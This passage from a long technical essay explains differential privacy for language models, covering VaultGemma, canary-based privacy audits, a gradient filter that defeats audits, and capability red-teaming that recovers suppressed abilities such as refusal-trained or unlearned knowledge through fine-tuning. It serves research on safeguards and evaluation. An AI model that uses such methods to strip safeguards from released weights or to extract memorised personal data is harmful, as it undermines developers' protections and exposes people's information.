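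For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, and the moments accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26. This lowers the upper limit on the 1% suspicion above from 99% to 3.4%. The improvement came entirely from a better proof, with no change to the training. Later methods calculate the loss more tightly still. As Modi and colleagues point out, the standard proofs assume that the attacker sees the model after every step, although a developer normally publishes only the final one.

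A developer can run DP-SGD and still not have the guarantee. Many developers shuffle the data and go through it in order, which is faster than drawing a fresh random batch each time, but report the ε calculated for random sampling. Modi and colleagues note that the usual theorem doesn't formally cover this. Other parts of the system may also use the data. *How to DP-fy ML* gives the example of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and which developers commonly build from a body of text without any privacy protection. Someone who downloads the weights also can't tell from them whether the developer added the noise. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) presents a scheme for making private training verifiable on existing graphics processors.

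### Why fine-tuning can't weaken the bound

The property that matters most for released models is post-processing: if M is (ε, δ)-private, then so is anything computed from M's output without further access to the data. The proof takes two lines. Let g be any function of the weights, let S be any set of results, and let R be the set of all weights that g turns into a result in S. Then

Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ R]
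≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

If g is itself random, the inequality holds for each way its random choices could turn out, and therefore on average.

DP-SGD already relies on the post-processing property during training. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) explains that the noisy gradient is private and that applying it to the weights is just post-processing. An attacker's fine-tuning is also post-processing, since it computes new weights from the released weights and other data. Pruning the network, merging it with another model and searching its internal activity for traces of a document are too. All of these are functions of the released weights, so the original ε and δ still apply.

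Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a model to extract a certain letter, and this works on 1 in 1,000 models trained without the letter. At ε = 2, it can work on at most about 7.4 in 1,000 models trained with it. The number of fine-tuning steps an attack needs is also a function of the weights, so the bound covers learning speed as well as outputs and contents. For a single record, this rules out the fast relearning that Lee and colleagues found with Korean.

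The guarantee is always relative to a model that never saw the record. If the letter is easy to guess and an attack already works on half of the models trained without it, the bound allows the attack to work on up to 93% of the models trained with it. The theorem still holds if an attacker has a copy of the letter and trains the model on it, but the model will then learn the letter whether or not the developer used it. The bound limits only how much the developer's use of the letter can help the attacker, so it gives little protection in this case.

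Refusal has no comparable property. A model's refusal of a dangerous prompt shows only how the released weights respond to that prompt, and does not limit how they might respond after fine-tuning. Differential privacy still holds after fine-tuning because its definition covers every possible set of weights, and therefore any computation that anyone could carry out on them.

### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a 1-billion-parameter model whose weights Google has published. In its technical report, *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) explain why they applied DP-SGD to all of pretraining. Developers more commonly use it only for fine-tuning, which protects the fine-tuning data but not the far larger body of text that the model has already learned from. The researchers warn that calling a model fine-tuned this way private can create a false sense of security, especially if anyone can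 download its weights.

The model was trained on the same data as Google's earlier Gemma 2 27B, about 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens. The privacy unit is one sequence. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where neighbouring datasets differ only in that one sequence is blanked out, leaving the total number of sequences the same.

The noise multiplier was only 0.614, so the noise in any one direction was typically smaller than the most a single sequence could contribute. This much noise can be enough because each sequence is rarely sampled. If 13 trillion tokens make roughly 13 billion sequences, and an average batch has 517,989 of them, a given sequence has about one chance in 25,000 of entering a given batch. Over the 100,000 training steps it would enter about four batches, and the attacker doesn't know which. The developers used a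 form of random sampling that the proof covers, and padded or trimmed each batch to a fixed size so that the hardware could process it efficiently.

VaultGemma's δ offers weaker protection than its small value suggests. With 13 billion sequences, 1/N is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, so δ is slightly larger than 1/N, whereas Fioretto and colleagues would advise making it much smaller. This probably matters little in practice, because protection weakens gradually with Gaussian noise, and the same training run also satisfies the definition for a smaller δ with a somewhat larger ε.

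The privacy unit, a single sequence, is a more serious limitation. A long document fills several sequences, and the developers' sampling could include the same document up to seven times. Repeated sequences count as separate units, so the stated ε doesn't cover all the copies together, and the bound for a group of sequences is weaker. In *VaultGemma*, a shorter announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that protecting each user would be better when a developer can tell which data belong to whom. That is rarely possible with web text. The tokenizer, which Google reused from earlier models, also isn't private.

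Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues also tested whether VaultGemma could reproduce its training data. They took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its output with the next 50 tokens. They counted a perfect match as exact memorisation and a match within an edit distance of 10% as approximate memorisation. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised a detectable amount. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, even though it used the older Gemma 2 recipe and newer recipes had led to less memorisation.

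This result is expected if the training worked as intended, but it is much weaker evidence than the proof. A million samples is less than 0.01% of the sequences, and the test detects only near-verbatim recitation in response to one kind of prompt. VaultGemma is also less capable than its non-private counterparts, which may account for part of the difference.

### Information outside the guarantee

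Differential privacy protects only the data that went through the private procedure. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a presentation by the US standards agency NIST, warns that somebody who hacks the server may find the original data there. The earlier training also doesn't protect data that a developer adds later. For this reason, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) includes VaultGemma, a privately pretrained model, to examine how it responds to fine-tuning on new sensitive text.

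The guarantee also doesn't cover text that people supply when they use the model, because that text was never part of the training data. A user who pastes a medical record into a prompt has disclosed it to whoever runs the model, and traces may remain in stored intermediate results. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, recovered 94% of the prompts given to GPT-2, an older language model, word for word from the model's internal activity. Bell also tried 1,536 ways of adding Gaussian noise to this kind of activity in language models, and none kept it both moderately useful and moderately private.

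Differential privacy also does not protect any fact that a model could learn from the rest of the data. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of a smoker who takes part in an early study which finds that smoking causes cancer. The smoker's insurer then raises the premium. This harms the smoker, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without the smoker's data, so by this definition it did not violate the smoker's privacy. If the definition ruled out such conclusions, researchers could not learn anything useful about people in general.

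The same goes for language models. Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact occurs in only one training sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know" it. This is slightly optimistic, since the bound allows one sequence to change the probability of an output by a factor of 7.4. If many sequences contain information about the fact, they expect VaultGemma will generally be able to provide it.

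## How is a privacy guarantee tested, and what do the tests teach about capability tests?

A privacy audit tests a training method by attacking it, then uses the attack's success to calculate a lower bound on ε. A proof gives an upper bound, so an audited lower bound above it is strong evidence of a mistake in the proof or the code. Audits of language models have so far found much less leakage than the proofs allow, but it is often hard to tell whether the models leak so little or the attacks are weak. This problem is worse for tests of dangerous capabilities, because there is usually no proof to compare them with.

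### How an attack becomes a value of ε

VaultGemma's developers looked for training text that the model would recite. An auditor sets the attacker an easier task, which is to guess whether the training data included a particular example. In its basic form, an audit goes like this:

1. Write a canary, an example that the auditor plants in the training data to test whether anyone can detect it.
2. Train many models in exactly the same way, half of them with the canary and half without.
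3. Let the attacker examine each finished model and guess whether its training data included the canary. A simple method is to measure how well the model predicts the canary's text and to guess "included" if the prediction is good enough.
4. Count the guesses. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the canary for which the attacker guesses "included". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models trained without it for which the attacker makes the same guess.

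The bound comes straight from the definition of differential privacy. Let S be the set of all models for which the attacker would guess "included". Training with the canary produces a model in S with probability TPR, and training without it does so with probability FPR. The definition therefore requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Applying the same reasoning to guesses of "not included" gives ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)), and the auditor reports the larger of the two bounds.

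In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model without differential privacy. Their attack recognised 49.6% of the canaries used in training and wrongly flagged 1% of those left out. If δ is negligible, these rates imply that ε is at least ln(49.6/1), or about 3.9. This model had no proved bound, but if a developer had claimed ε = 2 for the same training, the result would have contradicted the claim. With a false positive rate of 1%, ε = 2 allows a true positive rate of at most 7.4%.

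The two rates are estimates, so an auditor has to allow for chance. If the test used 500 canaries in training and left out another 500, a 1% false positive rate means that just five of the left-out canaries were mistaken for training data. Standard 95% confidence limits would allow a false positive rate as high as 2.3% and a true positive rate as low as 45%, which reduces the bound from 3.9 to about 3.0.

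The number of trials also limits what an audit can find. With 200 models trained each way, even an attacker who never makes a mistake can show only that ε is at least about 4, because zero false alarms in 200 trials is still compatible with a true rate of 1.8%. If a developer claimed ε = 8 but had forgotten to add the noise, an audit of that size could not detect the error.

### From thousands of training runs to one

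Early audits of DP-SGD trained hundreds or thousands of models. According to *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023), Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea strengthened the attack in 2020 by planting worst-case examples instead of ordinary ones. One of these planted examples, or canaries, lies in the direction along which the rest of the training data vary least, where other examples should do little to hide its effect. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) then compared attackers with different powers. An attacker with all the access that the standard proof assumes could learn about as much from DP-SGD as the proof allows. So a better proof could not lower ε for DP-SGD much without assuming a weaker attacker.

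Training a large language model a thousand times for an audit is impractical, but Steinke and colleagues found a way to audit one with a single training run. The auditor prepares, say, 1,000 canaries and tosses a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary by how well the model fits it, guesses "included" for the highest scores and "left out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

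If the training is ε-private and δ is negligible, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 88% for ε = 2. If an auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right, the simple estimate of ε is ln(90/10), or about 2.2. However, a method with ε = 1.6 could produce 90 or more right answers about 5% of the time, so the auditor can claim with 95% confidence only that ε is at least 1.6.

This needs a proof because the guesses all concern the same model, so they aren't independent, and the ε for one record gives a much weaker guarantee for 1,000 records changed together. Steinke and colleagues proved that the independent coin tosses solve both problems. Even somebody who has seen the model and knows how the earlier coins fell can't guess the next one correctly with more than the stated probability. The worst case is a method that reports each coin separately through a randomised survey,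 much like the one about drug use, so the auditor can calculate the odds as if the model had been trained that way.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the one-run audit found ε ≥ 1.8, and the proof gave ε ≤ 4. The auditor in this experiment saw every training step. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the audit method. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the method falls short of the true value even for simple Gaussian noise, however carefully the auditor tunes it. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, explain why with three algorithms that have no privacy at all, so that their true ε is infinite:

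- One picks a single record at random and publishes it. An auditor who has to guess about many records learns nothing about the others.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will probably be one of the harmless ones.
- A third takes a list of ones and zeros and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Somebody who knows all the entries but one can work out the last. The auditor, who has randomised every entry, can't work out any.

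Even the best possible one-run audit does little better than guessing on these three, though an audit with enough separate runs would eventually find the true value for all of them. In the odd-or-even example, the effects of different records obscure each other. This is also the main obstacle to auditing DP-SGD in one run, because every update adds many training examples together.

Later work has closed much of the gap for auditors who can watch the training. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for auditors revealing only their most confident guesses, and gets matching upper and lower bounds for Gaussian noise. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores themselves instead of reducing each to a yes or no. On CIFAR-10, with a proved ε of 8, its audit found about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for the original one-run method and 4.7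 for an earlier improvement. The audit assumes that the scores follow bell curves and that the other training data has almost no effect in the canaries' directions. For auditors who see only the final model, *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) improves the attack instead.

All these audits need the developer's help to insert the canaries. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, try to avoid this by comparing text known to be in the training data with text known not to be. But the two sets may differ in other ways. If the first consists of books from before 2020 and the second of books from after 2023, an attacker can tell them apart by vocabulary and topic, and a careless audit would find leakage even in a model whose output did not depend on its training data. Cebere and colleagues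 therefore estimate how well an attacker could sort the texts without the model, and attribute only the remaining success to the model.

### An audited ε of 1 where theory allows 4

Panda and colleagues gave the first audit of a language model to find a meaningful lower bound under realistic conditions, with one training run and an attacker who sees only the finished model's output probabilities. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and several other models with DP-SGD at a proved ε of 4. They made 1,000 canaries, used about half of them in training and made 100 guesses. Averaged over four experiments, their best type of canary gave ε ≥ 0.97 at 95% confidence. (If all 100 guesses had been right, the result would have been 2.99 at 99% confidence, so this audit could never have reached 4.)

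Most of the improvement over earlier attempts came from the canaries. Developers who test their models for memorisation often use strings of random tokens as canaries. Panda and colleagues instead ended each canary with a token that they had added to the model's vocabulary and that occurred nowhere else in the data. In the experiment without differential privacy, this raised the true positive rate from 4.2% to 49.6%. A developer who used only random canaries would have estimated an ε of about 1.4 and thought the training far more private than it was.

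The audited value also depended heavily on the details of training. The proved ε was 4 for every row here, all from the smallest GPT-2 model fine-tuned on a set of conversations:

| Audit of GPT-2 | Audited ε (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| New-token canaries, each used about 100 times | 0.84 |
| Each used about 10 times, over 100 steps | 0.91 |
| Each used about 10 times, over 1,000 steps | 0.43 |
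| Each used about once | 0 |
| Model trained to predict the whole canary, not just its ending | 0 |
| Random endings instead of new tokens | 0.05 |

A single zero does not show that the model leaked nothing, because the attack may have been too weak for those conditions, which resemble ordinary pretraining. VaultGemma, for example, was trained to predict whole sequences and used each one only about four times. An audit of this kind would probably find little leakage in VaultGemma, and that would be weak evidence that its true ε is much below 2.

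No single canary is best either. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used a language model to write unusual but mostly readable emails, and planted these as canaries while fine-tuning a 12-billion-parameter model on real company email. The most detectable canaries were stranger when fine-tuning adjusted more weights. When it adjusts only a small number of added weights, the model may not be able to learn very strange text.

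They also audited synthetic data, which is text written by a fine-tuned model that a company might release instead of the model itself. Searching this text for copies of the canaries misses some of the leakage, so they trained a second model on the text and tested which canaries it assigned a higher probability than expected. This test detected considerably more leakage because the second model combined many slight traces of the canaries.

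### A filter that defeats the audits

Modi and colleagues report that earlier audits of DP-SGD had come within about 30% of the proved ε under a range of assumptions about the attacker, so the proofs seemed nearly exact. They then made a small change to the training that brought the audited value close to zero in most of their experiments without changing the proved value.

Their change is a filter that scores every training example at regular intervals, usually by the largest number in its gradient, and drops the few with the highest scores. A canary has to be unusual to be detectable, so it tends to have a large gradient, and the filter tends to drop it early. In the main experiments, the filter removed between 6.5% and 10% of the training data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the canary was a blank image and the proved ε was 10. The audited ε fell from 3.71 to 0, while accuracy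 fell only from 98.6% to 97.9%. Deliberately mislabelled digits were harder to hide, and the audited ε for them fell from 2.45 to 0.69. In a few settings the filter did not help.

The proof still works because each example's score depends only on that example and the current model. Suppose one dataset has examples scoring 5, 3 and 1, and its neighbour has the same examples plus one scoring 9. Dropping the highest from each leaves 3 and 1 in the first and 5, 3 and 1 in the second, so they still differ by one example. The usual bound therefore applies to the next training step, and the total is the same as before. The filter doesn't lower the total because the proof has to cover examples that the filter never catches.

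One explanation for the result is that privacy has really improved. An example removed early in training has little chance to influence the final model, and the filter removes the examples that models are most likely to memorise. Modi and colleagues also tried to design an image that would avoid the filter, but at best they delayed its removal from about the 6th of 100 passes through the data to the 17th. When they audited the remaining MNIST images, none was as exposed as the canary had been without the filter.

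The other explanation is that the audits have a blind spot. They look for outliers, and the filter removes outliers, but ε covers every example that anyone could put in the data. Modi and colleagues found attacks that did get past the filter when they let the attacker choose gradients directly, which a developer can often prevent. In one attack, 500 canaries stayed just below the filter's threshold, and the audit gave the same very high value with the filter as without it. In another, two groups of canaries cancelled each other out until the filter removed one group and exposed the other, so the filter made the leakage worse. (These values are for whole groups of canaries, so they don't contradict the proved bound for one.)

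A defence can appear to protect privacy if the attacks used to test it rely only on the signal it hides. One previous defence disguised how confident a model was in its answers, which is the signal most such attacks use, but left the answers unchanged. An attack that used only the answers, on slightly altered copies of each image, recognised 28.5% of the planted examples with a false positive rate of 0.1%. When Modi and colleagues used their filter instead, the same attack recognised only 0.95%, which is some evidence that the filter does more than disguise the model's confidence.

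Both explanations are probably partly right. The filter seems to protect the examples it removes, and nobody has yet found a way round it for an attacker who sees only the final model and can't choose gradients. This doesn't show that the true ε is near zero. Modi and colleagues say that either the true value is lower than the theory predicts or auditors need new tests. They suggest that developers aim for a low audited value as well as a low proved one. This would encourage better audits, but an audited value becomes less informative once developers design their training to reduce it.

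The size of the gap also depends on how strict the statistics are. The near-exact audits and the main results for the filter used two common shortcuts: choosing the best test on the same models later used to evaluate it, and assuming that the results follow a bell curve. Without these shortcuts, and with half the models set aside for choosing the test, the audited ε for the *unfiltered* MNIST models was only 0.18 with 400 models and 0.89 with 1,000. A strict audit may therefore report a low ε even when there is no filter.

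### What a capability test can establish

An audit gives a lower bound on ε and a proof gives an upper bound, such as 1.8 and 4 for the CIFAR-10 models. If the lower bound is above the upper, there is a mistake somewhere. Xiang and colleagues list several mistakes found in private algorithms, including a flawed analysis of a standard technique, rounding errors in computer arithmetic and badly managed random seeds. Proofs rarely reveal the last two kinds because they describe an idealised program.

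Capability red-teaming, in which testers try to bring back an ability that a developer has suppressed, has the same structure with one part missing:

| | Privacy audit | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | ε | Recovery cost |
| A successful attack shows | ε is at least this high | The cost is at most this high |
| A failed attack shows | This attack didn't work | This attack didn't work |
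| A proof shows | ε is at most this high | Usually there is none |

The quick success of fine-tuning against RMU set a permanent upper limit on the effort needed to recover the capability from that model. TAR's resistance in its slowest setting did not set a lower limit on the effort needed to recover the capability from the TAR model. When a privacy audit fails to find a leak, the developer still has a proved bound, whereas a failed attempt to recover a capability establishes no bound and shows only that the methods tried didn't work.

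Such a list can still be good evidence. If several skilled teams with large budgets have tried many different methods, most attackers will probably fail too. Capability testers have one advantage over privacy auditors, because they can attack the same weights the developer plans to release. A privacy guarantee covers every model the training might have produced, which is one reason an audit based on a single run can miss so much. But attackers need only one method the testers overlooked, and they can keep looking for years after the release.

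Privacy audits also suggest how to make capability tests more informative. An auditor tests the attack both on canaries included in the training data and on canaries left out of it. A capability tester who reports only how fast a model regains an ability has measured something like the true positive rate alone, and can't tell recovery from new learning. Fine-tuning a reference model that never had the ability in the same way would allow the tester to compare the two, although training such a reference for a large model would be expensive.

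Testers can also check that their attack can succeed. Panda and colleagues' random canaries found almost nothing in models where the new-token canaries found a clear leak, so a zero from the random canaries was very weak evidence of privacy. The equivalent in a capability test is to hide an ability on purpose, for example by training a model to refuse, and confirm that the attack restores it. If the attack fails on that model, its failure on the developer's safeguarded model is no evidence that the safeguard works.

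A developer could also plant a harmless capability as a canary. It would teach the model invented facts, suppress them with the same method as the dangerous knowledge, and let outsiders try to recover them. Testers would not have to handle anything hazardous. Kaleem's invented birth cities were a small experiment of this type. But as the filter showed, a method may treat the canaries differently from the dangerous knowledge. Invented facts appear in a few documents that the developer wrote and can find again, while real knowledge of virology is spread through much of the scientific literature.

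## Can differential privacy cover a capability and not just a record?

Differential privacy can cover a whole capability, but only by keeping the model from learning much about the subject. A guarantee for single sequences, like VaultGemma's, gives no useful protection for a subject that fills more than about a dozen of them. A developer can instead protect all the training text on the subject as one unit, which limits how much training on that text can help an attacker. This also limits what the model can learn from the text for legitimate uses, and it doesn't cover anything the model could work out from the rest of its training data.

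### Group privacy

Group privacy is the weaker guarantee that DP for one unit implies for several units together. To see where it comes from, take three datasets. D₀ contains two sequences on some subject, D₁ contains only one of them, and D₂ contains neither. D₀ and D₁ are neighbours, and so are D₁ and D₂, so the definition applies twice. For any set S of models that training might produce,

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ
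≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ) + δ
= e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ

Removing k sequences takes k steps like these. The factor grows to e^(kε), and the added term becomes δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). That sum has k terms and the last is the largest, so the added term is at most k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ, which is how Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, state it. With VaultGemma's ε of 2 and δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the guarantee runs out quickly:

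| Sequences | ε | δ by the short formula | δ by the full sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00000000011 | 0.00000000011 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0000016 | 0.0000004 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 24 | 4.7 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | 38 | 3.4 |

Ten sequences hold about 10,000 tokens, roughly one scientific paper. The factor e^20 is about 485 million, so an attack that worked on one in a billion models trained without the paper could work on about half of those trained with it. With twelve sequences, the short formula gives a δ above 1, and with thirteen, the full sum does too. A δ of 1 or more rules out nothing, since no probability exceeds 1.

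This matters even for a single document, because the guarantee in *VaultGemma* treats repeated copies as separate units. A document that fills two sequences and appears seven times, the maximum, counts as fourteen units, too many for this bound to be meaningful.

The conversion is pessimistic because it must hold for any private procedure, so it ignores how DP-SGD works. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, calculated the privacy loss for a group directly. If each of k examples enters a batch independently with a small probability, usually only a few enter together, and each one that enters can shift the sum of clipped gradients by at most the clipping norm C. The direct calculation weights these shifts by their probability. In an example with 2,000 training steps, a sampling probability of 1% and a noise multiplier of 1, a standard software library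 using the generic conversion returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more. The direct method gave a group of nine an ε close to nine times that of one example, and ε still grew almost linearly with group size when it reached about 50.

Linear growth in ε is still far too fast for a capability. If VaultGemma followed the same pattern, ten sequences would have an ε near 20 with δ still tiny, and a thousand sequences would have an ε of about 2,000 or more. A better proof couldn't fix this, because that much text can overwhelm the noise. A billion tokens of Korean would make about a million sequences, and an average VaultGemma batch would contain around 40 of them. If their gradients all pointed the same way, they could move the sum by 40C at each of 100,000 steps, against noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6C.

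### Facts and passages that recur

Group privacy limits what a developer can promise, but in practice a model may learn much less than the bound allows. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, using invented facts about the capitals, leaders and currencies of places like "zephyria". They trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs (passes through the data). Five facts occurred once per epoch, five others three times, and so on up to 60 times. They counted a frequency as sufficient if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least 0.5.

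Without noise, a pre-trained GPT-2 learned facts that occurred once per epoch. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per epoch. At ε = 13 and ε = 6 it learned no fact at any frequency, so 900 repetitions over the whole run weren't enough. A GPT-2 that started from random weights needed 30 repetitions per epoch at ε = 1,311 and learned nothing at any stricter setting. (For the pre-trained model at ε = 1,311, the paper gives a threshold of 7 repetitions in one place and 30 in another. The 30 may belong to the model with random weights.)

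These values of ε guarantee almost nothing. At ε = 13, the formal bound allows one sentence to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 440,000, and 60 copies to change it by far more. The bound would have allowed the model to learn every fact, but the noise prevented this. That result might seem to suggest that a developer could keep a dangerous subject out of a model with a modest amount of noise and ignore the formal bound.

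I would be wary of that for two reasons that a developer can check. — 

The experiment was small, with 580 sentences per epoch and batches of 64. VaultGemma used a similar noise multiplier with batches about 8,000 times larger, so the noise in its averaged gradients was thousands of times smaller. At that scale, a number of repetitions too small for GPT-2 might be plenty. Ramesh and colleagues also tested only whether the model could complete a sentence, and didn't fine-tune it to see whether it would relearn the facts unusually fast.

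VaultGemma has memorised some passages, although its developers detected no memorisation in about a million randomly chosen samples. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested passages that a model was more likely to have memorised. They selected 14,460 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. Each was 100 tokens long, occurred there at least five times, and began with 50 tokens that always had the same continuation. Given the first half, VaultGemma reproduced the second half exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a non-private model trained with a similar recipe. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

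Diwan and colleagues attribute the difference from the developers' result to frequency. A random sample consists mostly of text that occurs once, which models rarely memorise, whereas a guarantee for single records is weakest for text that occurs often. One of the passages that VaultGemma completed was a hash, a string of random-looking characters that nobody could guess from its first half. VaultGemma learned strings like this despite having a much stricter ε than any in the GPT-2 experiment, which fits the difference in scale. These findings don't contradict the proof, because the generic bound allows the chance of extraction to grow by a factor of 22,000 for a passage in only five training sequences, and a passage that occurs five times in the Pile may occur far more often in VaultGemma's larger training set.

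The same study also looked for personal information, using prompts such as "Email address of {name} is" with common first names. In 2 of 200 queries, VaultGemma produced details that matched a real person. Diwan and colleagues say this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation, because they couldn't check the training data. The 1% rate is also very rough. Six templates and ten names make only 60 different prompts, and they always took the model's most likely continuation, so many of the 200 queries must have repeated earlier ones.

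### A whole domain as the privacy unit

The definition of DP works for any privacy unit, so a developer can choose one larger than a single record. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways to protect everything that one user has written. One method trains with a guarantee for single records and converts it into a guarantee for the group. The other averages each user's gradients and clips the average once. Zhao and colleagues apply the second idea to reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each training problem and a program checks them. They combine the gradients from all of a problem's answers before clipping the result to a maximum norm of C, so each problem can move the sum by at most C, however many answers it has. If they clipped each answer's gradient separately, a problem with eight answers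 could move the sum by up to 8C.

A developer could treat a subject in the same way. Suppose the unit is a domain, such as all the virology in the training data. D contains this domain and D′ lacks it, so a model trained on D′ is the reference model. Now fix an attack, a target score on a virology exam, and a budget of steps, tokens or dollars. Let p be the probability that training on D produces a model that the attack can bring up to the target within the budget, and let p_ref be the same probability for D′. By the definition and the post-processing property,

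p ≤ e^ε · p_ref + δ

The definition also applies to the models on which the attack fails, which gives a second limit:

p ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − p_ref − δ)

The lower of the two limits applies. If δ is negligible, the attack's greatest possible chance of success is:

| Chance on a reference model | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2% | 5.4% | 15% |
| 20% | 22% | 54% | 89% |
| 50% | 55% | 82% | 93% |
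| 90% | 91% | 96% | 99% |

The guarantee is useful only against attacks that rarely work on reference models, which never saw the domain. At ε = 1, an attack that succeeds on 2% of reference models can succeed on at most about 5.4% of the models trained with the domain. For an attack that succeeds on 90% of reference models, the first inequality gives an upper bound of 245%, which is no limit, and the second gives 96%, which is hardly better.

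Because the inequality holds for every fine-tuning budget, it also bounds how much fine-tuning recovery takes. Suppose 2% of models trained without Korean become fluent within 50 million tokens of fine-tuning. If a developer trained on Korean with a domain-level guarantee of ε = 1, at least 94.6% of the models this training could produce would need more than 50 million tokens to become fluent under the same attack. The same reasoning applies to any other attack on the released weights.

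The developer would still have to measure the 2% figure. To show with 95% confidence that an attack works on fewer than 2% of reference models, the developer would have to train about 150 of them and see the attack fail on every one. A different attack might work much more often. Differential privacy lets the developer apply what it knows about the reference model to the released one, but it doesn't show how fast a reference model can learn.

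Copyright researchers have used a similar comparison. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) compares the probability that a model infringes the copyright in a particular work with the probability that a safe model trained without the work does so. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) develops a related guarantee called near access-freeness, which needs no added noise and can use an ordinary training algorithm. But it restricts only the model's outputs. A model could satisfy it with the entire training set encoded in its weights, so the guarantee would give little protection against someone who had the weights. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) adds that near access-freeness gives no guarantee against someone who sends many prompts.

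### Why not leave the domain out?

As ε and δ approach zero, p approaches p_ref for every attack and every budget. Training must then produce almost the same distribution of models with the domain as without it. A developer could make the two distributions identical, without adding noise, by deleting the domain before training. Deletion needs no more information than the private method, which also requires knowing which documents belong to the unit.

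A larger ε allows some learning, but the bound applies equally to good and bad uses. Suppose 2% of reference models answered a doctor's questions about vaccines to some standard. At ε = 1, at most 5.4% of the models trained with the domain could meet that standard. With VaultGemma's noise and sampling, a billion tokens of virology would together be limited to the influence that VaultGemma allowed for a single sequence of 1,024 tokens.

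A developer could add noise only in the steps that train on virology text and train normally on everything else. The permitted text is the same in both datasets, so training on it counts as post-processing with respect to the virology text. This would preserve the model's other abilities, but it wouldn't let the model learn any more virology.

Domain-level DP makes more sense if the developer doesn't know which subject will turn out to be dangerous. The developer could, for example, divide the training data into 10,000 topics and treat each topic as a unit. The model could then learn what many topics have in common, such as grammar or basic arithmetic, but little that is specific to any one of them. User-level DP works well for a similar reason when a developer wants a model to learn the habits that many users share but not the details of one person's life. But people usually want a language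 model to know about particular topics, so protecting every topic equally would remove much of what makes the model useful.

The boundaries would also be hard to draw, since a single paper may concern virology, statistics and public health. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) describes a related difficulty with prompts, which is that language has no universal unit of sensitive information. Protecting an entire conversation requires a prohibitive amount of noise, while protecting single words often leaves enough context for someone to infer what was hidden.

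### Secret protection

A developer might settle for protecting particular pieces of information within a subject. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trading company that trains a code-completion model on its own code but doesn't want the model to reveal one team's algorithms to another. Because the company owns the data, it can decide how much leakage to accept. The paper proposes a guarantee called secret protection, which limits the probability that anyone who has the model can reconstruct a secret.

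The guarantee uses two numbers for each secret, *p* and *r*. If nobody could guess the secret with probability above *p* before seeing the model, nobody can guess it with probability above *r* afterwards. For a random ten-digit access code, *p* is one in ten billion, and the company might set *r* at one in a thousand. It can choose a lower *r* for a more sensitive secret.

Secret protection also has a looser notion of neighbouring datasets than ordinary DP, which usually hides whether a record was in the data at all. Here neighbouring datasets contain the same number of files and differ only in the secret parts of the files that contain one particular secret. An attacker may know which files contain which secrets. An employee could therefore learn that the company has a secret investment program and which common software libraries it uses, but should have little chance of reconstructing the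 algorithm.

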